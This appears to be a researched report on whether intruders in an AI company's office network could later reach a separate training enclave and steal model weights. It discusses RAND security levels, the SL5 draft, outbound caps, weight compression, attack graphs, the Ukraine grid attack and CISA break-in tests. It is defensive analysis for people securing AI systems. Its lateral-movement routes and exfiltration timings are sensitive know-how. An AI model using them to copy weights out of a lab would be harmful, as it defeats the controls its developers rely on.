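# Whether an Intruder in an AI Company's Office Network Can Reach a Later, Isolated Training Cluster

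## The claim that early intrusions matter, and the reply

An AI company trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can also run the model outside the company's monitoring and train away its guardrails.

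State intruders may enter an AI company's network years before the company trains a model they would go to great lengths to steal. One view is that these early intrusions determine who can take the model's weights later. The reply is that the company can keep the weights in a new cluster that has no connection to the systems the intruders entered.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of model weight theft by December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) relay claims from unnamed insiders that state actors were regularly stealing leading models' weights, but describe no particular theft. Much of the evidence on the dispute therefore has to come from how AI companies work and from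 intrusions in other fields.

### The office network and the enclave

A hypothetical AI company has two thousand employees, most of them in San Francisco. Recruiters, lawyers, researchers and engineers carry company laptops and share the same email, chat, documents and code hosting. These systems make up the office network, or corporate IT. An identity system, such as a company directory or a single sign-on service, verifies who each user is and controls what they can open.

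The chips that train the models are in a data center several hundred miles away, as are most copies of the weights. A researcher writes training code on a laptop in the city, saves it in the code-hosting service and sends it to the data center to run. About forty engineers maintain the machines there. They connect to them through a jump host, a guarded machine that is the only entrance for administrators. When a server hangs, they restart it over the management network, which is used to start, configure and repair servers and is separate from the connections that carry the servers' work.

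Real companies do not always keep weights isolated. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to scale this back. Even a company that ended this practice would have copies in several places. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on finished models, internal use, the service sold over the internet, and installations run by customers.

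Suppose a recruiter opens a malicious attachment and an intruder gains control of the laptop. The intruder now has a foothold, meaning continuing unauthorized access to at least one machine or account in the organization. Moving from there to other machines and accounts is called lateral movement, and the time until somebody discovers the intruder is called the dwell time. A separate RAND report notes that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training cheaper or better, are hard to centralize because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An intruder can steal many of them without leaving the office network. A company can, however, gather the weights on a few guarded servers.

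To protect against that possibility, a company can train and store its valuable models in an enclave, a set of machines built and guarded separately from its other systems. It may segment the enclave from the rest of its network, so that traffic between them passes only through controlled points, or air-gap it, so that it has no network connection to the outside.

### RAND's five security levels

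How much separation a company needs depends on which attackers it wants to stop. In a 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What RAND adds for storing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Sensitive data stay inside the company |
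| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights sit only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network |

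Isolation therefore comes in at the two levels that deal with state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an operation at the top level is equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also exempted weights in production use from the completely isolated network, since customers have to reach those models online. The dispute over early footholds therefore mainly concerns models that a company is still training or keeps for its own research.

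*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If both are right, the two companies have advanced little in a year and a half, though Thiergart's figure is a personal estimate and the newspaper's rests on unnamed sources. The companies are still working on security, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their recruitment of people from the intelligence services.

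### The claim in four steps

For an intrusion into the office network today to end in stolen weights some years from now, four things must all hold:

1. The foothold survives until the enclave is in use.
2. A route leads from the foothold to the enclave.
3. The intruder can use that route without being stopped.
4. The intruder can get the weights out.

An intruder who has copied passwords or created an account can keep access after losing the laptop they first broke into. RAND writes that most state-type intruders persist for years before discovery, but the study it cites is about zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of. A flaw that stays secret for years gives an intruder a way back in, but it does not show that intruders stay hidden that long. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gives a more direct example, the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019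 and in which Russian intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to the organizations they had chosen. The SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the SL5 Standard, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Access gained in December 2026 would have to last 13 months to reach the start of that period and three years to reach its end.

Even without a cable between the office network and the training cluster, an intruder may have a route through a login that works on both, an engineer who uses both, or a file that someone carries from one to the other.

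Guards, alarms and second approvals can still stop an intruder who has found a route. Access to the office network helps the intruder get past them, because the company keeps notes on its own weaknesses there. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about an unfixed flaw that testers had recorded in internal documents and chat channels. The researcher believed it would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers unnoticed. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, an intruder reading those channels would have learned of the flaw too.

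The difficulty of getting the weights out depends partly on their size. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. At ten megabytes per second, one terabyte takes a little over a day to transfer; at ten kilobytes per second, it takes about three years. A strict cap on outgoing data could therefore stop an intruder who had succeeded at every other step. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought they were incredibly useful and would disrupt little work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

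All four conditions must hold, and together they can be no more likely than the least likely one. The early foothold also matters only to the extent that it gives the intruder a better chance than an attacker who starts from nothing on the day the enclave opens.

The best-known calls for early action rest mostly on lead time rather than on early intrusions. In 2024, RAND called for investments "starting today" because some of the needed measures may take years to put in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists strong weight security among the things that need an early start, for the same reason. This argument would hold even if no spy had ever entered an AI company's office, since an unfinished enclave protects nothing. It supports building early, but it does little to show whether an intruder who is already inside will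 still have an advantage once the enclave is finished.

Harris and Harris come closer to the claim about footholds. They write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party's intelligence services, and that security "can't be bolted on later". One of the more than 100 specialists they interviewed, a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence, shared this assessment. But they count recruited or coerced employees, as well as hacked machines, as penetration, and they publish no technical evidence of a lasting foothold at any lab.

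### The reply

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner states this reply and tries to answer it. He imagines a reader who does not care whether somebody steals GPT-4, because only the weights of far stronger models matter and those are a few years off. His main answer is that the labs are already developing the algorithmic secrets behind those models, and that these secrets need protection years before the weights do. He grants that securing weights does not matter much yet, but argues that the work has to start early because it takes a long time. The reply therefore largely holds for weights.

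In the strongest version of the reply, the company buys new machines and installs them in a new facility. It gives them their own logins, software and administrators' computers, so that nothing in the cluster has ever been on the office network. It completes the separation before it trains any model that a state would put its top effort into stealing, so valuable weights never exist on a machine that the intruder can reach. The company does not have to find the intruder or even know that there is one, because an intruder who stays in the office network for a decade still cannot reach the weights from there.

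The reply has practical appeal too. Thousands of people use an office network to exchange messages with the outside world all day, and no company can watch every exchange closely, but an enclave has few users and few purposes. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which many employees need to know and one engineer can memorize.

Some current plans depend on reasoning of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues write that facilities and hardware need planning years in advance and can't be retrofitted on short notice. Yet the SL5 Task Force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* earlier gave the aim as three to six months. The two positions are compatible if a company prepares the facilities and hardware early and moves in late. In the intervening years, the company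 keeps working in its ordinary office network, along with any intruders there. It must then move its people, code and data into the enclave within six months without bringing an intruder along.

Supporters of the reply find its timing the hardest part to promise. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. In the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October 19, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and had studied which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped work. It had not added matching physical security, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

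A company may also learn too late that a model is valuable. Nevo's proposal for a national security effort, which the think tank IFP published, includes small pilot facilities that could, in an emergency, house models "discovered to be critical to secure after training". Such a model has already spent months on ordinary machines. An intruder could have copied it before the move, or could look for a copy that somebody forgot to delete. RAND lists these stray copies as a separate attack route.

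### Newly built and independent

According to the reply, an old intruder cannot reach the enclave because the enclave is new. That conclusion also requires the enclave to be independent of the office network, meaning that it has no security dependencies there. A security dependency is anything whose compromise would compromise the system that relies on it, and a recently assembled cluster can still have one in the office network.

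Suppose the invented company opens its enclave with new machines but lets engineers sign in with their usual company accounts. The machines then rely on an identity system that has been running in the office for years. An intruder who controls that system can pose as an engineer on the day the enclave opens. An old cluster with its own accounts and no outside connection would be safer from this intruder than the new one.

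The same distinction applies to hardware. Harris and Harris want a new data center with security built in from the start, and they warn that a project using the existing supply chain could install Chinese-made back doors along with the equipment. Staff pose a similar problem. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert, so the new enclave will have to admit people who have worked in the old office and may still live near it.

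An enclave that starts out independent of the office network can also become dependent on it. A company might open an enclave with separate accounts and then, three months later, connect it to the company directory because engineers keep losing their second set of passwords. Such a dependency could arise through the network routes, the identity system, the engineers and their laptops, or the software, equipment and media that people bring in. For each, the test is whether an intruder who controlled it in the office could use it to reach the weights.

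## What a separate training enclave consists of

The most detailed public design for an enclave is version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, a draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It is a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers only the measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and later versions will add many others. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief of security and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but this does not imply that they endorse it.

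The design has two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, and researchers write code and run experiments there. It contains one or more weight enclaves, which hold the machines that work directly on the weights of protected models to train them, adjust them, run them or study their internals. If the invented company adopted this design, its office network would stay outside both zones, and so would an intruder on a recruiter's laptop.

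| Layer | What the draft requires | Step of the claim it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No connection between the SL5 Network and outside networks | Finding a route from the office |
| Weight enclaves | A second boundary around the machines that hold weights | Finding a route from the outer zone |
| Signed code | Only tested and signed programs run beside the weights | Using a route without being stopped |
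| No interactive coding | Nobody writes and runs programs on the spot beside the weights | Using a route without being stopped |
| Two-person approval | Two authorized people must agree to sensitive operations | Using a route with one stolen account |
| Guarded rooms | All equipment and access points are in shielded, locked rooms | Finding a physical route; carrying the weights out |
| Outbound cap | Hardware limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave | Getting the weights out |

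None of these layers blocks the first step, the survival of the foothold in the office network.

### The two zones

The air-gapped network can extend over several sites, including an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. Each line needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Researchers would then not have to move to a data center in the desert. However, part of the isolated network may be in the same building as recruiters and other office staff, and its traffic crosses hundreds of miles of land that the company does not control.

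The rules for weight enclaves are stricter. Each one must be in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another. To move a large model between two weight enclaves, a company must carry it on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several data centers. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could get around this by exchanging their training updates once a day on physical media.

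A weight enclave is connected to the outer zone because researchers need to send code in and get results out. An intruder who reached the outer zone would therefore have a path towards the weights, and the remaining layers control what can pass along it.

### Code, approvals and rooms

A researcher at the invented company who wants to try a new training method can write the code and test it quickly in the outer zone, on confined machines with limited privileges. The company's AI models can do the same, and Thiergart and colleagues intended such automated research as a main use of the design.

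Before the code can run on a protected model, it has to pass further tests and receive a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and any machine can check. Machines in the weight enclave run only signed code. The researcher also cannot try out commands there interactively, because that would mean running unreviewed code. An intruder using the researcher's account would face the same restrictions.

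The AI chips have to enforce some of these rules themselves, in case an intruder takes over the server that houses them. They check signatures, decrypt the weights only inside the chip and deny the server access to the memory that holds the weights. Chips on sale do not yet do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on the server's main processor. Even with signature checks, an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a program that leaks data.

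Two people must approve operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them, and at least one must be from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The company can enforce this by splitting a secret between the two, so that neither can act alone. An intruder who controls one engineer's account would then need a second engineer to approve the request, knowingly or by mistake.

All of the network's equipment, including the screens and keyboards that researchers use, must be in rooms that follow US government rules for handling intelligence secrets, so an engineer cannot connect from an office laptop. The rooms have interlocking double doors and shielding against radio signals, and wireless devices are banned. Two authorized people must be present at all times. These measures make it harder to bring in a device that would bridge the air gap or to leave with a drive containing model weights.

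### The cap on outbound data

The last layer is a hardware device at the edge of the weight enclave that limits how much data can leave per second. It is meant to work even if an intruder has defeated all the other layers and nobody has noticed.

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it at one megabit (a million bits) per second takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. An intruder who first compresses the weights tenfold needs about 19 days.

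Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, cutting the time needed to steal them from months to days. They ran their full tests only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. The table applies these compression ratios to the illustrative model.

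| Compression | Time to send at 1 megabit per second | Cap that would stretch the theft to a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 507 kilobits per second |
| 10 times | 19 days | 51 kilobits per second |
| 16 times | 12 days | 32 kilobits per second |
| 100 times | 1.9 days | 5 kilobits per second |

The strictest cap in the table, 5 kilobits per second, still allows some work. A 500-word page of plain text is about 24,000 bits, so roughly 18,000 pages can leave each day. That may be plenty for a small team reading results but far too little for thousands of AI agents whose output other machines need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only summaries or totals. They acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and that a company would need other controls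 if they are not.

A cap only delays theft, so its value depends on how soon somebody notices. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about 14 months. In that time, an intruder with the full megabit per second could send the uncompressed model out twice. But the company's own traffic would use some of that capacity. Data leaving the weight enclave would also only reach the outer zone, which is itself air-gapped, so the intruder would still need a way out of there.

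The main attraction of an upload cap is its simplicity. One proponent argued in a 2024 forum discussion, *Did you consider using hypervisors with guest OSes or VMs*, that a limiter can run on a simple processor, so people can be more confident about what it does than about what a modern operating system does.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list three questions that could change the design. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and has employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. But a company can check only the records it may lawfully see, and Thiergart and colleagues think it may need the government's help. That help could be slow, since Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that the government's clearance process is too slow for the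 AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens.

The second question is whether any long-distance line can be secured against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If not, transfers too large for the cap would have to travel on physical media. The third is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in the data a company brings into the enclave.

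The appendix adds some narrower questions. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether chips with the required protections will arrive in time, how low the outbound cap should be, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also ask how much assurance a company gains when its own security chief certifies its secure rooms, as the draft currently allows. Under government accreditation, someone outside the company would make that judgment.

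Staff vetting matters most against an intruder who has been in the office network for years. Two-person approval and guarded rooms both rely on trustworthy staff, and a state could have used that time to learn which employees might be open to bribery or pressure.

### A segmented part of a shared cloud

A company can separate its training machines much more cheaply by renting chips in a commercial cloud and using software settings to control which traffic may reach them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of basic measures for AI systems, recommends firewalls, intrusion detection and segmentation for training in the cloud. It also recommends access based on each employee's role and a second proof of identity at login.

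These measures can stop an intruder who has only a recruiter's laptop, because the recruiter has no permission to reach the training machines. They are less effective against an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, because that account can be used to change the rules remotely. To cross an air gap, someone would have to install a physical connection or carry a device into the room.

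Companies may also have several such clouds to protect. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic has partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and uses several kinds of chips, each with its own security design. If every site holds the same weights, a thief can target the least secure site. By contrast, the SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one building and aims to minimize the software inside it.

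Existing data-center standards offer limited help with either approach. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, they do not define weights, or the copies saved during training, as critical data. The links between AI chips also lack points where a defender could inspect traffic, so a firewall at the edge of the cluster could not inspect what passes between them. The think tank concludes that companies must either treat an AI cluster as an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. NIST published the first draft of its own analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, only in July 2026.

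### What AI companies run today

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of their commitments are voluntary.

Anthropic's commitments show how far current practice is from the SL5 design. In May 2025, the company introduced stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is distinct from RAND's SL3. According to its report on the change, the security measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers.

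One of those measures, a limit on outgoing traffic, resembles the outbound cap. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic explained that such a limit makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. But Anthropic still expected to reach strict limits only later. The SL5 cap would also sit inside an air-gapped network, whereas Anthropic's models in 2025 were serving customers over the internet.

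The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy keeps the ASL-3 measures and adds protection against insiders. The policy also names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, which is a more ambitious standard than Anthropic has claimed for its own systems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists weight security among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. The concern is that a weapon-maker could obtain a model without its safeguards, not that a state could use the model for its own AI industry. By August, the models' growing skill at hacking had become a larger concern. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that this skill drove more changes in the new report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security.

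Outside estimates are consistent with the aims of ASL-3. Faisal places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same *Financial Times* report and places both companies below SL3. By both estimates, neither company has reached the levels RAND designed for state attackers, though Anthropic's isolated prototypes are a step towards them.

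### Models that customers use

A model that customers reach over the internet cannot have an air gap, and the volume of its answers also makes a strict cap on outgoing data impractical. If 100 million people each received ten pages of text a day, their answers would require about 280 megabits per second. An intruder able to use all of that capacity could copy out the illustrative 2-terabyte model in 16 hours.

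An intruder would normally get much less, because most of the traffic goes to real customers. Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. On their assumptions, if each account received ten pages of text a day, stealing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 16 years. Adding one image per account per day would cut that to about four months. Adding images, voice or video to a service therefore gives an intruder more room to hide data.

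In 2025, Thiergart listed whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5 as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly answers it by proposing a special-purpose site for running finished models, with data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND believes such a site could be built today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its view of SL5 in 2024. But the site would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a service that has millions of customers and changes every few weeks.

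For ordinary services, companies can protect the weights on machines that remain online. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a method called confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the part of the machine that processes sensitive data and restricts what its operators can see. This makes a stolen administrator account less useful to an intruder. But the machine is still connected to the outside world, so the method isolates the weights less than an air gap would.

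A model used only inside the company is easier to isolate because employees can go to a guarded room to work with it. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has no plans to release the model.

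Developing a model may still involve many people outside the company. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. Companies use such feedback to improve a model's behavior. If the model were air-gapped, the company would have to bring the reviewers into secure rooms, carry the model's answers out to them, or find a substitute for their judgments.

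The isolation also ends if the company decides to sell the model, because it must then copy the weights to machines that customers can reach. The enclave keeps the model from a thief until then, but afterwards the thief can try to steal the copies outside the enclave, which have weaker protection.

### What isolation costs researchers

Isolation slows down everyday work. Suppose a training run at the invented company fails at two in the morning. In an ordinary cluster, an engineer can log in from home, investigate and try a few fixes. Under the SL5 design, the engineer must travel to a guarded room and have a colleague present. If the approved tools don't reveal the fault, the engineer must write a new one and have it tested and signed before it can run in the enclave with the weights. Meanwhile, the expensive chips may stand idle.

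The air gap also affects researchers who never work with the weights, because the outer zone has no internet connection either. They cannot download a software package or consult an online coding assistant from their workstations. The company can partly compensate by running its own models inside the network, but outside software and data still have to pass through screening.

Protecting the company's research ideas as well as its weights would be more disruptive. For the highest level of protection, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a ban on remote work, on-site living quarters and travel restrictions. No one could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rules would allow no exceptions, even during an outage. Thiergart thinks that the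 extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

A company can protect its weights without accepting all of these drawbacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it could aim for level 4 for weights and only level 2 for ideas, if it thought the weights were more likely to be a target. Most researchers could then keep working in the office network, while a smaller group dealt with the enclave. However, an intruder in the office could still steal many of the ideas. More files and people would also have to pass between the office network and the enclave than if all research took place behind the air gap.

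The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, though they largely agreed on the facts. Neither side generally denied that strong security is needed or that its cost is high. The measures' worth depends on how valuable the model is, which a company may not know until training is well under way. Until then, its engineers have good reasons to ask for exceptions, such as a permanent link for moving training data or a way to restart servers from home.

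## Network routes from the office to the cluster

An intruder can move laterally through any connection or stored login they find. A permanent data link or a remote way to restart servers can therefore complete a route to the cluster, even if it looks harmless to the engineer who asks for it. To know whether a recruiter's laptop endangers the weights, a company has to examine all of these connections and logins together.

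### Paths through a network

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) maps how an intruder could move through a network, using a diagram called an attack graph. Its points are machines, accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow from one point to another means whoever controls the first can also control the second. If a path of arrows leads from the intruder's first machine to a target, the intruder can reach the target.

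The three Microsoft researchers wanted to stop what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an intruder on one machine uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over more machines, then does the same from each of those.

Suppose the invented company has a jump host but no air gap. A small part of its attack graph might look like this:

```
recruiter's laptop → technician's account
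technician's account → engineer's laptop → jump host → training server → weight store
technician's account → monitoring server
management network → training server
```

A support technician once signed in to the recruiter's laptop to fix it, and the technician's login is still stored there. The same technician administers the engineers' laptops and an office server that displays the cluster's temperatures. An intruder on the recruiter's laptop can therefore reach the weight store in five steps, through an engineer's laptop and the jump host.

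The company now sets the jump host to accept connections only from machines in a guarded room. This removes one arrow and breaks the path. A month later, a contractor investigating a cooling fault connects the monitoring server to the management network and forgets to disconnect it. The intruder again has a five-step route, this time avoiding the jump host.

| Network | Other points within the intruder's reach, out of seven | Can the intruder reach the weight store? |
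|---|---|---|
| As first drawn | 6 | Yes, through the jump host |
| Jump host refuses office laptops | 3 | No |
| The same, plus the forgotten link | 6 | Yes, through the management network |

Deleting the technician's stored login would cut both routes, but only for an intruder who starts on the recruiter's laptop. An intruder who starts on the technician's computer could still use the second route. Cutting links close to the weights protects against more starting points, if the company finds every link that leads to them.

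Dunagan and colleagues studied an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines, where forgotten access rights were common. Administrators changed jobs and kept their old privileges, or somebody might give a large group access to a machine for a demonstration and never withdraw it. An intruder who took over almost any machine could then take over many others. The researchers' software suggested which access rights to remove, and with it an administrator could find, in a few hours, changes that would cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could start a large attack.

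Reducing the number of machines that could start such an attack from 100,000 to 4,000 would be a great improvement in an office, but it is not enough for an enclave, because someone stealing weights needs only one. The graph also covered only logins, group memberships and administrators' privileges, so it would miss a software flaw or a stray cable. It recorded logins over a short period, such as a week, and could miss an account that somebody uses once a quarter.

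### The routes a training cluster keeps

NIST's July 2026 draft divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone connects the cluster to outside networks, such as the internet or the company's wider network. A link to the office is therefore a normal part of the design. A company that wants an air gap has to find another way to do everything the link does.

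Researchers usually enter through login nodes, the machines where they sign in, submit training jobs and look at results. Many people may share a few nodes, so an intruder who takes over one can try to take over the account of everyone who signs in there. Administrators use a jump host, which has fewer users and is easier to watch, but it brings the most powerful accounts together on one machine. An intruder on an engineer's laptop may also be able to use a connection the engineer has already opened.

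A company may let employees work from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a remote computer act as if it were on the internal network. The encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it does not stop someone who connects with a stolen login. NIST considers firewalls and VPNs often inadequate against stolen logins, insiders and supply-chain tampering. It recommends zero trust, an approach in which systems check every request, wherever it comes from.

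This can prevent an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model, but it depends on which component. An intruder who controls the service that checks requests can approve their own requests, so NIST overstates the protection when it says that compromising one component is not enough to steal the model.

The management network is a particularly powerful route. Each server contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that works even when the server has crashed. An administrator can use it to restart the server, change how the server starts up and replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system. An intruder with the same access can plant code that survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the hard drive. Known flaws in these controllers include leaked logins and insecure interfaces that give full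 remote control.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because an intruder can use them to spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating them and guarding them as closely as anything the company owns. But engineers have a strong reason to want easy access to them. NIST writes that hardware in the newest AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. A new cluster that engineers manage from an old office console would depend on the office network.

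Storage links can expose the model's weights to an office intruder. Clusters use data transfer nodes to exchange large files with outside storage at high speed. During training, the company also saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. The foundation points out that these copies are portable. If an ordinary backup system collects files from both the office and the cluster, it may put checkpoints where an office intruder can read them.

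Monitoring links mostly carry information out of the cluster, such as temperatures, error messages and records of who signed in. They give an intruder a way in when the monitoring software also accepts commands or updates from the office. A data diode, which is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, would prevent this. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial control systems, recommends diodes for access that should be "monitoring only" and warns against relying on software settings.

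The firewalls between these zones have their own administrators, passwords and flaws, and whoever controls a firewall can open an unplanned route. The foundation warns that office monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with traffic inside the cluster. Even when defenders see something suspicious, they may hesitate to disconnect machines because idle chips are expensive.

### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

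The standard example of an intruder moving from office computers to a separate network is the 2015 attack on three regional power companies in Ukraine. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center and the training institute SANS, traces the attack to March of that year. The attackers emailed Word and Excel files to office and IT staff. When a recipient agreed to turn on a file's macros, which are small programs inside it, the file installed remote-control software called BlackEnergy 3 without needing a software flaw.

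The attackers spent more than six months inside the companies, collecting logins, gaining wider privileges and moving through the office networks. E-ISAC thinks they probably soon left the first infected machines and worked through authorized users' accounts. If so, removing BlackEnergy from those machines would have left the attackers with other ways in.

Dispatchers controlled the substations from a separate part of each network, but it could be reached from the office side by VPN. The attackers entered with stolen logins, and the VPN apparently required no second proof of identity. The firewall allowed remote administration, and press reports suggested that nobody was continuously monitoring the control network.

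The attackers then had to learn how to operate the equipment. Each of the three companies used a different system to manage its grid, and the attackers learned them all. They also wrote malicious firmware for the devices that pass commands to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

On the afternoon of December 23, the attackers struck all three companies within half an hour. They locked dispatchers out of their workstations and used the companies' own control software to open the circuit breakers. At least 27 substations went offline, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.

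The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, wiped computers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of calls blocked at least one company's customer line. Staff had to switch to manual operation.

ICS-CERT based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organizations and could not independently review the technical evidence. It suspected that the attackers had used BlackEnergy to obtain logins, but did not know whether the malware played a role in the outage. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services, while E-ISAC did not attribute the attack.

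According to both reports, the attackers crossed from the office network through remote access with valid logins. They had months in the office network to find that route and learn what to do at the other end. E-ISAC advised asking why each trusted connection exists and removing it unless the need for it outweighs the risk. It suggested opening the remaining connections only for limited periods, with an automatic cutoff.

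The Ukrainian control networks already existed, so the attackers could look for connections to them from the start. An intruder waiting for an AI company's enclave could study only the plans and the people building it until the enclave opened. Stealing a model also means moving terabytes out, whereas opening a circuit breaker takes only a short command. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence that patient intruders can find and use a route, but weak evidence about whether they could get the weights out.

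### Government break-in tests

Authorized testers explain where they got stuck, which real attackers rarely do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs long tests in which its staff imitate capable intruders. CISA (2023) describes a test at a large infrastructure operator. In July 2024, CISA published the results of a test at a federal agency, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes one at a second infrastructure operator.

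| Test | Time | How far the testers got | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | 3 months | Workstations beside two sensitive target systems | An extra login prompt at one target; lack of time at the other |
| Federal agency, 2023 | 5 months before they revealed themselves | All of a group of Solaris servers; after a separate break-in, all of the Windows network and a machine at a partner organization | Without Windows logins, they could not cross from the Solaris servers |
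| Infrastructure operator, reported in 2024 | About 3 months | The Windows network in about two weeks, several sensitive systems and an operator's dashboard | They found no path to the network of industrial control devices |

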